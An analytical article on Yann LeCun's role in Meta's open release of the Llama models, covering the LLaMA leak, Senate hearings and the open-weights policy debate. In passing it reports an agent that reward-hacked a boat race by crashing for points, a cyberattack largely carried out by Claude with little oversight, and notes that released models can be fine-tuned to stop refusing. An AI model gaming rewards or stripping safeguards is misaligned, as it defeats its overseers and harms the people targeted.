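# Yann LeCun and Meta's release of the Llama models

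## The first LLaMA, its leak and the senators' letter (February to June 2023)

Yann LeCun is a French computer scientist who won the Turing Award, computing's top prize, for work on neural networks. He worked at Meta, the owner of Facebook, from 2013 until late 2025, and was its chief AI scientist when it began releasing its Llama language models in February 2023. At first only approved researchers could download the models and run them on their own machines, but later almost anyone could. OpenAI did not allow this with the models behind ChatGPT. LeCun says he built none of the Llama models, but he argued inside Meta for releasing them and became the policy's best-known defender in public.

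In Goldman's *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* (2024), LeCun recalls that before he took the job, his first question to Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, was whether the company would open-source the work of the AI laboratory it wanted him to set up. Zuckerberg told him not to worry, since the company already open-sourced its platform software. The laboratory is now called FAIR, for Fundamental AI Research. LeCun directed it until 2018 and then became chief AI scientist, a post in which he ran no product. In 2023 he described his work to senators as research, development strategy and scientific leadership, according to the hearing transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

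### Weights, open weights and open source

A language model predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the numbers it learns in training, which a fairly short program uses to produce text. LeCun told the senators that LLaMA's code was "very simple and not particularly innovative" and that the weights were the expensive part. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its maker. They can also fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller set of data to change its behaviour.

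A model has open weights if anyone may download them, usually under a licence, whether or not the developer publishes the training data and code. "Open source" is an older and stricter term from software. The Open Source Initiative, which coined it, rejects licences that forbid a whole kind of use, such as commercial use. In October 2024 the group accused Meta of "polluting" the term by applying it to Llama, as Goldman reports. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, answered that nobody owns "these two English words".

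A company cannot take back a model's weights once they are out, because they are easy to copy. The largest LLaMA has about 65 billion weights. At two bytes each, they fill 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive and takes about three hours to send over a 100-megabit connection. By contrast, Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA*, the paper that introduced the models, that training the largest one took about 21 days on 2,048 specialised chips. A commenter in *Meta open sources LMs competitive with Chinchilla, PaLM*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, estimated the cost at two to four million dollars at the rental prices of the day. Every copy works as well as the original and needs no connection to Meta, so the company can neither switch it off nor repair it.

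### Galactica and the application form

In November 2022, three months before LLaMA, FAIR released an online demo of Galactica, a language model whose training data included 48 million scientific papers. LeCun promoted it in a post, preserved in Hasnain (2022), saying that from typed text Galactica "will generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything". Users soon got it to cite papers that did not exist and to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta took the demo down after three days, on 17 November. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it. Happy?" LeCun wrote, according to VentureBeat's *What Meta learned from Galactica* (2023).

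Meta took down only the Galactica demo, the web page open to anyone that had caused the outcry. It left the weights in place and told researchers that they could still have the models, in a statement reproduced in the blog post *bigshot chief scientist of major corporation cant handle criticism* (2022). Joelle Pineau, who led FAIR, later told VentureBeat that the company had probably misjudged what people expected of Galactica and that today "we would just manage the release".

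Meta limited access to LLaMA by requiring researchers to fill in a form. When someone asked LeCun why, he replied that the last time Meta had made a language model available to everyone, people "threw vitriol at our face" and predicted the end of the fabric of society. In its launch announcement, Meta (2023) instead said it was limiting access to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse".

The New York Times (2023) later reported a third reason for the restriction, citing people familiar with the discussions. A team in Paris had a model called Genesis nearly ready and wanted to release it openly. Meta's legal and policy staff objected that this might give powerful technology to people with bad intentions, and that Meta would be blamed. Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned Zuckerberg that an open approach could draw regulators. LeCun, however, had long argued that open release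 would bring in outside developers and help Meta catch up, and in January 2023 he told Zuckerberg that the company had to match OpenAI. Zuckerberg wanted to release something quickly, and Genesis became LLaMA. The three reasons can all be true, but LeCun's attributes the restriction to outside critics and omits the objections from Meta's own lawyers.

### What Meta released, and on what terms

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes. Earlier work had asked how to get the best model from a fixed training budget, and had recommended, for example, training a model of 10 billion weights on about 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Touvron and colleagues observed that a developer pays for training once but pays for running the model every time someone uses it, so it can make sense to train a small model for much longer than that. They found that their smallest model was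 still improving after a trillion tokens.

| Model | Weights | Training tokens | Size at two bytes per weight | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 billion | 1.0 trillion | 13 GB | 35.1 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 billion | 1.0 trillion | 26 GB | 46.9 |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 billion | 1.4 trillion | 65 GB | 57.8 |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 billion | 1.4 trillion | 130 GB | 63.4 |

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. GPT-3, the 175-billion-weight model that OpenAI had introduced in 2020, scored 43.9 on it. LLaMA-13B scored higher, though it was less than a tenth of the size and ran on a single graphics chip. It also led on five of the seven common-sense tests for which both models have scores, sometimes narrowly (79.2 against 78.9 on one). The largest LLaMA scored a few points below the best models of Google and its subsidiary DeepMind on MMLU, but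 matched or beat them on many other tests. The team trained the models only on publicly available text, two-thirds of it from the web archive CommonCrawl, and listed the sources with their proportions.

LeCun is not among the paper's fourteen authors, and the acknowledgements do not mention him. His contribution at launch was publicity, some of it wrong. In the post that VentureBeat quotes, he wrote that Meta "releases all the models [to] the research community under a GPL v3 license". The GPL, an open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell software if they pass it on under the same terms, covered only LLaMA's code. Meta released the weights under its own revocable licence, which permitted only non-commercial research, and decided on applications case by case. The survey *ChatGPT Alternative Solutions* (2024) notes the same split between a GPL licence and research-only models.

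LeCun's thread also introduced LLaMA as "Open-Source" (ArnoldIT, *Does a LLamA Bite?*, 2023). Guillaume Lample, one of the paper's authors, announced that the weights were "open and available" (Marginal Revolution, *New Facebook/Meta LLMs*, 2023). Before the leak, however, LLaMA was neither open source nor, strictly, an open-weight model. Readers on LessWrong noticed the mismatch at the time, and one of them named LeCun among the sources of the confusion.

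### The leak

That lasted about a week. Someone posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. BitTorrent is a file-sharing system in which everyone who downloads a file also passes pieces of it to others. A copy of Wikipedia's article at iiab.live dates the torrent to 2 March 2023, while CyberScoop dates the 4chan post to Friday, 3 March. Someone also filed a request on Meta's code page to add the torrent link there.

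Futurism reported that the leaker was most likely a person to whom Meta had given access. According to a second-hand account in *Meta open sources LMs competitive with Chinchilla, PaLM*, people with authorised copies found that their files had the same digital fingerprints as the leaked ones, which suggests that Meta had not marked each recipient's copy. However, the leaker had reportedly left a script with a personal download address in the package, so Meta could probably have identified the account it belonged to.

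According to *Runaway LLaMA*, users put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and Meta sent takedown requests. The requests could remove individual web pages but not the torrent, and Clegg later told Goldman that trying to contain the model had "felt a bit like Swiss cheese". Meta also said it would not give up its open research practices, as Guzman (2023) reported on 8 March in *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate*, and developers were asking for more.

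LeCun defended the policy at length in a New York Times interview that May, which the NZ Herald reprinted. He called the growing secrecy at Google and OpenAI a "huge mistake". On misuse, he argued that small numbers of people could already produce disinformation and hate speech, and that social networks could stop such material from spreading. That argument is reasonable for public posts on Facebook but much weaker for fraudulent private messages and malware, which don't have to pass a content moderator.

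### The letter of 6 June 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg, with fraud and malware among their main concerns. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. In their five-page letter, published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley (2023), they accepted that access to a full model permits research that closed systems make difficult, and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses. They also worried that a few incumbents might come to dominate AI if expertise stayed inside those companies.

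The senators objected to this release, arguing that a company that runs its model on its own servers can correct it when abuse appears, whereas LLaMA would now "always be available to bad actors". They reported that LLaMA would write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta had released LLaMA for researchers to build on, without the fine-tuning that teaches a chatbot to refuse such requests. The senators documented little misuse: people had used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and Stanford researchers had withdrawn Alpaca, a chatbot they had built on it, after it gave wrong and troubling answers. They wrote that it was "easy to imagine" LLaMA being used for spam and cybercrime.

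The charge that "Meta should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated" is much stronger. According to The New York Times, Meta released the model to 4,000 researchers and soon had more than 100,000 requests. A plan that depends on thousands of strangers all keeping a promise is a poor one. If each of the 4,000 recipients independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing the files on, the chance that none of them did would be 0.999 to the power of 4,000, or about 2 per cent. The true odds are unknown, and some of the 4,000 may not have had the files in the first week.

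Blumenthal and Hawley also wrote that Meta appeared to have made no "meaningful risk assessment" before the release, and that its paper and model card (a short fact sheet about a model) offered little beyond measurements of bias. This was partly unfair, because Touvron and colleagues had also run about 100,000 prompts to test for toxic language, and found that it increased with the size of the model. They had measured truthfulness too, and the largest model's answers were true 57 per cent of the time. But they wrote that these tests were "not sufficient" to understand the risks, and none of the tests covered fraud, malware or the consequences of the weights leaking. According to the later reporting about Meta's lawyers, executives had argued over misuse before the launch. The senators were therefore wrong to suspect that nobody had thought about it, but Meta had gone ahead after its own staff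 had warned it.

The senators mentioned LeCun in one sentence of the letter, writing that Meta called the release a leak, yet LeCun had said that open models were "key" to the company's commercial success. They gave no source. The most likely one is the May interview, in which LeCun said, "The platform that will win will be the open one". If so, they overstated what he said. LeCun was predicting which kind of platform would prevail, and the reporter, not LeCun, explained in the article how wide use of Meta's tools could entrench the company. In any case, the remark is weak evidence about the leak, because he made it about two months after it, and Meta had been sending takedown requests in the meantime. The remark does fit what he had been telling Zuckerberg since before the launch. Meta had a commercial motive for openness, but that is far from proof that it wanted these weights on 4chan.

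The senators attached nine questions and asked for answers by 15 June. About a week after the letter, VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries* relayed news that Meta was preparing a successor for commercial use.

### What LeCun later told Senator Heinrich

At a Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing on 19 September 2023, Senator Martin Heinrich asked LeCun whether safety staff at Meta, or at any developer, could really judge if putting a system "into the wild" was a good idea. LeCun replied that the first LLaMA "was not made open source". He said Meta had barred commercial use and vetted the people who could download the model, all researchers and academics, to test what the system could be used for. He added that open language models had been around for three years and "the harm has not materialized so far".

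The first point is correct, and it contradicts what he had posted in February. The vetting did take place, but *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), the press release Senator Josh Hawley's office issued with the letter, says the vetting and safeguards "appear to have been minimal". LeCun gave Heinrich no criteria or numbers. He also didn't mention that the weights had been on 4chan within about a week, an odd omission from a description of who could download them.

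The three quiet years he cited are little guide to LLaMA's risks, because the earlier open models were much weaker. On MMLU, where guessing among four options earns about 25, GPT-NeoX-20B scored 33.6 and a 30-billion-parameter version of OPT, Meta's previous model, scored 26.1, against 63.4 for the largest LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues had written that no earlier open model could compete with the leading closed ones, and the senators had already pointed out that LLaMA differed from its public predecessors in "size and sophistication".

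He therefore left most of Blumenthal and Hawley's questions unanswered. He did not say whether anyone at Meta had estimated the chance that the weights would spread beyond the approved researchers, what technical measures were meant to prevent that, or what the company had since done to trace misuse. He also did not explain why Meta had given researchers the weights instead of letting them query the model on Meta's servers, an alternative the senators had raised in their fifth question to Zuckerberg.

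## The decision to release Llama 2 (July 2023)

LeCun told Goldman that after the leak, he and other Meta leaders were surprised by how many researchers and developers wanted LLaMA. People wrote to him, Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. LeCun recalls them writing, "You have to open-source that stuff," because it could "create an entire industry, like a new internet". LLaMA's licence barred commercial use, so a company could not lawfully build a product on the leaked weights. Goldman gives the example of a law firm that might want to train its own legal model and own the result.

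### The debate inside Meta

Meta's leaders argued over Llama 2 in weekly calls. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, the head of FAIR, wanted a wide release. They thought the model would improve faster and more cheaply if outsiders could work on it, which would help Meta catch up with its rivals. Bosworth also supported a wide release, according to *LLM-pilled*, French Tech Journal's report on a talk LeCun gave in June 2026 at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris.

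Pineau did not favour releasing everything. In October, she said in *Meta generative ai models open source* (2023) that FAIR shares its work with a smaller group "when we don't know what the harm could be". Her support for releasing Llama 2 therefore implies that she thought Meta understood the model's risks well enough.

The executives on the other side, whom Goldman does not name, asked how Meta could charge for a model once customers were used to getting it free, and what would happen legally if someone used it for a hacking spree. Galactica and LLaMA had already brought the company two rounds of public criticism. The legal worry resembles the one Meta's lawyers had raised before the first LLaMA, and the leak had since made it more concrete. But because of the leak, criminals already had a capable model, so keeping Llama 2 private would have denied them less.

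Zuckerberg, who controls about 61 per cent of Meta's voting shares, made the decision. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who ran GenAI, the product group that built Llama 2, told Goldman that Zuckerberg spoke to "everybody who was either for, anti, or in the middle". In 2024 LeCun remembered Zuckerberg saying, "Okay, we're just going to do it." LeCun's version at VivaTech was "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." Meta evidently went ahead with its plans for a commercial release despite the senators' letter.

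### Why give it away?

Meta earns its money from advertising in free products, and it wanted a language model for those products whether or not it shared one with others. OpenAI sells access to its models, so it has to charge less if a free model is nearly as good. Meta loses little by releasing one because it was not selling a model. Zuckerberg made this argument in a July 2024 essay that Goldman quotes, writing that open release "doesn't undercut our revenue" as it does for closed providers. Patrick Wendell, a cofounder of the data company Databricks, described the strategy as "commoditizing the market" so that no one gains a monopoly.

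Zuckerberg also did not want to depend on a competitor for AI. Apple and Google run the app stores through which Meta reaches people's phones, and they had often constrained what it could offer, which he had long resented. Outside help was another reason for the release. David Evan Harris, a former research manager for responsible AI at Meta, says in Nover's *Why Meta opened up* that open release "gets a lot of people to do free labor for Meta", because they find ways to make the model better and more efficient.

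But Abhishek Nagaraj, a business professor at Berkeley, told Goldman that the policy was "hard to justify" on purely economic grounds. In 2023 the sums were small compared with Meta's annual revenue of about $135 billion. Meta used about 3.3 million chip-hours to train the Llama 2 family, which would have cost roughly $7 million to $13 million at the rental prices behind the earlier estimate for LLaMA, excluding salaries and failed experiments. By late 2024 the company expected capital spending of up to $40 billion for the year, which made the executives' question about revenue much harder to dismiss.

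Much of this business case comes from statements made in 2024, so it may make the debate look tidier than it was. On the day of the release, Zuckerberg wrote only that a more open ecosystem "would unlock more progress" (Confino, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta's A.I. models open source*). Meta added that outside developers would find and fix problems. LeCun was already making the argument about catching up before the first LLaMA.

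### How much was LeCun's doing?

In a post on X on 27 November 2025, shortly before he left Meta, LeCun wrote that his contribution was pushing for Llama 2 to be open and that he had not worked on any Llama model, according to Blockchain.News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Role in Llama AI Models* (2025). He said that about a dozen people at FAIR in Paris had built the first model and that the GenAI organisation had built versions 2 to 4.

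He had a reason to distance himself from Llama by then, because Llama 4 had flopped that spring. Still, the 2023 papers support him. LeCun did not co-write the LLaMA paper, and he is not among the 68 people listed under "GenAI, Meta" on *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023). But the two groups were less separate than his post suggests. Zuckerberg had drawn the GenAI team partly from FAIR, and Hugo Touvron is first author on both papers.

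Two other versions give LeCun a larger role. Nover writes that LeCun proposed open release for the first model, then called Genesis, and that Zuckerberg agreed. The details closely match the earlier report in The New York Times and probably come from it. In that report, LeCun favoured openness and Zuckerberg told him over dinner, "I think you're right." But LeCun's advice to Zuckerberg that day had been to match OpenAI's technology and build an assistant that could act on the internet. Meta then released LLaMA only to approved researchers, so if LeCun proposed open release at that point, Meta did not adopt the proposal.

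The other version comes from Landymore's *Mark Zuckerberg's Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*, a Futurism article based on a Financial Times interview. Landymore writes that Zuckerberg ordered LeCun to develop a language model, and that LeCun agreed on condition that it would be open and free. The interview, Heikkilä's *Computer scientist Yann LeCun*, does not support this. Heikkilä reports that LeCun set three conditions when he joined the company in 2013: he would keep his post at New York University, he would not move to California, and the new laboratory would publish its results. On Llama, Heikkilä writes only that LeCun "insisted the model was released openly". Landymore seems to have combined the two passages.

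The evidence best supports the more modest account, in which LeCun had wanted openness since 2013, did not get it for LLaMA, and was one of at least three senior people who argued for it with Llama 2. Even "insisted" is a little strong, since he could not make the decision himself. The account's main weakness is that most of it comes from LeCun, in two interviews, a post and a talk. Al-Dahle confirms that Zuckerberg consulted people on all sides, but nobody else has said on the record how much LeCun's arguments influenced the decision. Zuckerberg also had commercial reasons to release Llama 2, and might well have done so without LeCun.

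### What Meta released

On 18 July 2023, Meta, with Microsoft as a partner, released Llama 2 in three sizes, each as a base model and a chat version. A base model has only learned to continue text. To make the chat versions, Touvron and colleagues first fine-tuned the base models on 27,540 examples of good answers. They then collected more than a million human judgments of which of two answers was better, and used them to train two scoring models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Finally, they trained the chat versions to give answers that scored well.

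| Model | Released in July 2023? | MMLU score (base) | Toxic output (base) | Toxic output (chat) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Yes | 45.3 | 21.25% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 13B | Yes | 54.8 | 26.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama 2 34B | No | 62.6 | 21.19% | 0.02% |
| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 68.9 | 24.60% | 0.01% |

The toxicity figures are the share of answers that an automatic test rated as toxic. They show how much fine-tuning reduced toxicity, but Meta also released the base models, which had no fine-tuning. Touvron and colleagues warned that developers should deploy the base models "only after significant safety tuning".

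Llama 2, which Meta gave away, competed with OpenAI's cheaper model, GPT-3.5, but was well short of its best, GPT-4. On MMLU the largest Llama 2 model almost matched GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0, while GPT-4 scored 86.4. It was much weaker at programming, solving 29.9 per cent of the problems in one test, against 48.1 for GPT-3.5 and 67.0 for GPT-4. When people compared its chat version with ChatGPT on about 4,000 prompts, they preferred Llama 2's answer in 36 per cent of cases and called it a tie in another 31.5 per cent. Those prompts included no programming or reasoning.

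Meta trained each model on 2 trillion tokens, 40 per cent more than the largest LLaMA. It disclosed less about the sources of this data than it had for LLaMA. Touvron and colleagues described the data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". They had removed some sites that held a lot of personal information, and *Llama 2*, a review in the newsletter Interconnects, complained that they did not name them. Goldman writes that the undisclosed data included material from Facebook and Instagram, but Touvron and colleagues say they used no data from Meta's products or services. They were in a better position to know than Goldman, but without a list of the sources, nobody outside Meta can check.

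### The licence and the words "open source"

The licence allowed commercial use, as the developers had asked, but a company with more than 700 million monthly users needed separate permission from Meta. Goldman says this rule was mainly meant to deter Meta's big competitors. A use policy also banned crime and warfare, among other things. Harris told Nover that "the threat of lawsuit is the enforcement", a threat that may well deter Google but will not deter anonymous fraudsters.

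The Open Source Initiative objects to Meta's use of "open source" because of these limits and the undisclosed data. The group pointed out that Google and Microsoft had switched to the term "open weights" for such models. Clegg compared the critics to people who think vinyl is the only true way to hear good music. He argued that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would meet the group's definition.

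Clegg's reply is somewhat persuasive about the data, since a definition that excludes nearly every strong model isn't much use for telling them apart. But it doesn't justify the licence. Meta could have chosen a standard open-source licence, as it did in 2026 when it released a new model, Muse Glimmer, under the widely used Apache 2.0 licence. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called this "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old".

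### The safety work LeCun described to Senator Heinrich

In his September 2023 answer to Heinrich about judging risks before a release, LeCun also described "a very thorough process" for Llama 2. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence transcript, he first said that Meta had curated the training data so that "the most controversial, toxic content was eliminated".

LeCun's statement to the senators was wrong. Two months earlier, Touvron and colleagues had written that they "chose not to scrub toxic data" from the training text. They removed the sites with personal information but did no other filtering, and they estimated that about 0.2 per cent of the documents were probably toxic. They left these in because a model that has seen hate speech is better at detecting it, heavy filtering can accidentally remove text about minority groups, and the chat versions needed fewer safety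 examples afterwards. The choice is defensible, but it is the reverse of what LeCun described. He had not worked on the model, which may explain the mistake.

LeCun's claim about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model produce harmful output, was better supported. He said that a group independent of the developers had spent thousands of hours on it. Touvron and colleagues give no total, but they report that more than 350 people took part, including contractors, outside firms and specialists in cybersecurity and election fraud. If each spent six hours, the total would exceed 2,000 hours. Over several rounds with the smallest model, the number of successful prompts a tester found per hour fell from 1.8 to 0.45. The testers also tried to get help with nuclear, biological, chemical and cyber weapons, and Touvron and colleagues describe what they found as "marginal" and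 mitigated.

Meta held back the 34-billion-weight model because it had not had enough time to red-team it. When asked for a scam email requesting 10,000 dollars, the kind of fraud that had worried Blumenthal and Hawley, an early chat version wrote one, but the final version refused. However, Meta tested only answers in English, and Touvron and colleagues acknowledged that the testing "could not" cover every scenario. Refusals also offer limited protection because anyone can download the base model instead or fine-tune the chat version to stop refusing.

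LeCun then told Heinrich that Meta had distributed the model "in a limited way" to friendly hackers at DEF CON, a security conference, and had fixed "whatever was bad". DEF CON ran from 10 to 13 August 2023, more than three weeks after the release. By then anyone who accepted the licence could download Llama 2, so nothing the hackers found there could have informed the decision Heinrich was asking about. LeCun ended his list with a bug bounty, a scheme that rewards people for reporting weaknesses, which he placed after the conference.

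Such reports could help Meta build a safer successor but could not fix the weights it had released in July. In *Model Details*, the fact sheet for Llama 2, Meta calls it "a static model" and promises improved versions later.

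## His case before the Senate and against safety researchers (2023 to 2026)

On 25 July 2023, a week after Meta released Llama 2, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Dario Amodei testified before Blumenthal and Hawley's subcommittee on how to regulate AI. Bengio, of the University of Montreal, had shared the Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, studies how people could keep control of machines more capable than themselves. Amodei runs Anthropic, which sells access to its Claude models and does not release the weights. LeCun was not at the hearing, but he has spent much of the time since arguing against the three witnesses' views.

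### The case against open release

Amodei objected, as Blumenthal and Hawley had in their letter, that a company can cut off abusers or correct a model only while it runs the model on its own servers. After release, "it's entirely out of your hands", he said, according to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023). People who have the weights can also remove the safeguards. Bengio said that training a large model might cost a hundred million dollars, but adapting a released one for online trolling is very cheap. His "immediate fix" was to avoid releasing more large pre-trained models. He thought governments could achieve this because very few companies could train them.

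None of the three opposed open source in general. Bengio had advocated it throughout his career and thought that only a tiny minority of open code was dangerous. Amodei said the risks of the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and he objected more to releasing ever stronger models than to Llama 2 itself. Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity specialists and found that AI could supply some of the expertise needed for a biological weapon, though incompletely and unreliably. Amodei saw a substantial risk that it would supply the rest within two to three years.

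On liability, Russell said nobody would think a company selling enriched uranium in supermarkets was absolved by a label advising customers not to put too much in one place. He also wanted regulators to force companies to withdraw systems that broke certain rules, such as by helping terrorists build weapons. A company that had released a model's weights could close its own download page but could not withdraw copies that others had already downloaded.

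The uranium comparison, like Hinton's question about open-source nuclear bombs, which Bengio repeated, depends on a level of danger that LeCun disputes. But released weights cannot be recalled however dangerous they are, as the leak of the first LLaMA had shown.

### Infrastructure and guardrails

LeCun made his case to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence on 19 September 2023. He told the senators that the AI systems released so far were "basic infrastructure", which companies have to customise before they are much use. He said that the software behind the internet started out as commercial products, and that the open versions won because they were more secure and easier to adapt. His written statement, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), gives Linux and Apache as examples.

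Mark Warner, the committee's chairman, said this sounded like the social media companies' promise to democratise access and work out the guardrails afterwards. "I don't think we ever put our guardrails in place," he said. LeCun replied, without answering the question, that open platforms were the best way to make fast progress.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, testified beside him. Ding accepted the comparison for the internet's basic protocols but was less convinced that it applied to specific, powerful models. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, he said, it can set rules for its use, and researchers can still experiment with it. OpenAI already kept Chinese developers off ChatGPT this way. However, researchers can do less with access through a company's servers than with the weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology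 adviser, argues in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that open-weight models are especially valuable for research because people can study and modify them more freely.

The infrastructure comparison fits repairs poorly. People who run Linux want fixes for its flaws and install them, but a fraudster does not want a safer model and can keep using the old one. The guardrails on closed models were not strong in 2023 either, though. Warner noted that users had needed "very little push and pull" to get ChatGPT past its protections, and he counted this as a reason for openness, because openness lets more outsiders test a model.

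### Attackers and defenders

LeCun also adapted the line about a good guy with a gun. He said there were "considerably more good people" with AI than bad ones, and that they had more education and resources, so AI was the countermeasure against AI attacks. He cited social networks, which had become much better at removing terrorist propaganda and other harmful material because of progress in AI. Nvidia made a similar argument in July 2026, when it launched an industry alliance that describes open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities", according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

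Ding answered that accidents happen even when everyone means well. He described an OpenAI system that was supposed to race a boat around a course but learned to collect points by crashing, because its designers had specified the reward badly. This is a good reason not to leave safety to the developers alone, which was what Warner had asked about. It is a weak argument against open weights, because a closed model can have the same fault and outsiders may be slower to find it.

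LeCun's argument relies on examples from social networks, where the defender owns the platform and can delete what an attacker posts. But defenders have no such advantage against a biological weapon. One successful attacker could do enormous harm, even if many people were working on vaccines.

### Who controls the assistants

Senator Jon Ossoff said he was not sure what LeCun was proposing and asked whether he wanted the law to require openness. LeCun said it should "certainly not be mandated" but also "should not be regulated out of existence." He then described a future, perhaps a decade or two away, in which AI assistants handle all of people's dealings with the digital world and hold all human knowledge. "That cannot be proprietary; it's too dangerous," he said. Such systems would have to know every language and culture, and he thought this was possible only if a very wide range of people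 contributed, as with Wikipedia.

This is his best argument, and nobody at the hearing rebutted it. Hawley, one of Meta's harshest critics, had said in July that AI controlled by two or three corporations would be "the true nightmare". The argument also gets stronger as models improve, because whoever controls them gains more power.

LeCun's argument supports having many independent suppliers, but open weights are only one way to get them. Llama was also not much like Wikipedia, because only Meta decided what went into the original model, though anyone could alter their own copy. LeCun's more recent Project Tapestry fits the argument better. French Tech Journal describes it as a federated-learning scheme, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data.

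LeCun conceded in his written testimony that not "every model can or should be open sourced". He did not say how to decide which ones should stay closed. He came closest in his answer to Ossoff, when he said the "basic technology" should be open but not necessarily the products built on it. When Warner asked whether companies could be trusted to test their own systems, LeCun said that this was why regulations existed, and gave driving assistance and medical imaging products as examples.

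LeCun and Amodei therefore agreed that some models should be open and others should not. Amodei and Bengio wanted the government to test powerful models before release, whatever their purpose, while LeCun wanted it to regulate products. But a base model such as Llama 2 is not a product in his sense, so his rule would leave base models unchecked, even though a company cannot recall them once it has released the weights.

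### The claim that language models cannot reason

LeCun told Warner that current language models were "not capable of planning" and "not capable of reasoning". He said they could retrieve plans from their training and adapt them, but that this was closer to memory than to planning. In his written testimony, he made the weaker claim that they had "limited abilities to reason". He expected that systems that could plan would arrive over the next decade or so, and that they would be built in a very different way.

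As of late 2026, the claim LeCun made aloud no longer holds. Language models plan and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have found computer-checked proofs of famous open problems in mathematics. Developers achieved this largely by training language models further rather than switching to the design he had in mind.

He also makes a broader claim that is harder to test. "We're never going to get to human-level intelligence by training LLMs," or large language models, he said at Davos in January 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported. In June he conceded that they were superhuman at translation and some coding. He may be right that they will never match people at everything. His favourite example in 2023 was that no robot could clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher. But a model could still help someone break into a computer network without matching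 people at everything, so this claim gives little reassurance about misuse.

LeCun's arguments about competition, research and culture don't depend on models being weak. His safety case is weaker if models can reason and plan, because he then has to rely on defenders staying ahead or on the different kind of AI he hopes to build.

In an October 2023 post, LeCun wrote that powerful systems driven by objectives would be safe because their builders would set the objectives and guardrails. This argument conflicts with releasing the weights openly, since anyone who downloaded them could try to change both. LeCun did not address this conflict in the post.

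### The charge of regulatory capture

The same post contained his best-known attack on the closed laboratories. DailyAI dates it to 29 October 2023, days before a British government summit on AI safety, and a forum thread titled *Regulate Us!* reproduces the text. LeCun was replying to Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk. He accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and of attempting regulatory capture, or shaping rules to suit the companies those rules are supposed to restrain. He said Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio were instead "giving ammunition" to people who wanted to ban open AI research.

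Hassabis denied the charge two days later in a CNBC interview, reported in NBC Chicago's *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He listed three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as deepfakes, misuse by bad actors, and loss of control over very capable systems. He said misuse raised a question about who should have access. He wanted to start discussing regulation well before "the eve of some of these dangerous things happening".

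LeCun had some grounds for concern. If governments had adopted Bengio's immediate fix, it would have stopped Meta from releasing a successor to Llama 2, and companies selling access to closed models would have gained. But Meta also had a commercial interest in avoiding regulation, and a claim isn't false just because a company benefits from it. The charge also doesn't explain why Bengio, Hinton and Russell had reached similar views, since they had no closed model to sell. LeCun called them "singular-but-vocal exceptions" among academics, but gave no figures.

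In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. The bill did not ban open weights, and amendments limited its shutdown requirement to copies the developer still controlled. However, a developer could still have faced liability for versions that others had cheaply modified, which is a much bigger worry for a company that gives its weights away.

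LeCun opposed the bill for the reason he had given in his October post, that governments should regulate products and not research and development. Bengio, Hinton and Russell supported it. Anthropic asked for changes and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. If the closed laboratories had been united behind strict rules to shut out open competitors, OpenAI and Google would probably have supported the bill, but they opposed it, as Meta did. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September.

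### LeCun and Anthropic

LeCun then focused on Amodei. In 2025, someone on Threads asked whether Amodei was a "doomer" or a promoter of hype. LeCun answered that he was a doomer who kept working on human-level AI anyway, so he must be "intellectually dishonest and/or morally corrupt" or have a "huge superiority complex", according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*.

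This leaves out the explanation Amodei had given the Senate in 2023, that Anthropic hoped to start "a race to the top on safety" by building strong models carefully. That strategy may not work, since it also adds another competitor to the race, but someone could honestly believe in it.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported a cyberattack that AI had carried out with very little human oversight, and Senator Chris Murphy called for tougher regulation. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of using questionable studies to frighten people into accepting rules that would disadvantage open models, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. The attackers had used Claude, a closed model, so the episode did not show that open weights were more dangerous. Anthropic could detect the attackers and close their accounts, which illustrated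 what Amodei had told the Senate.

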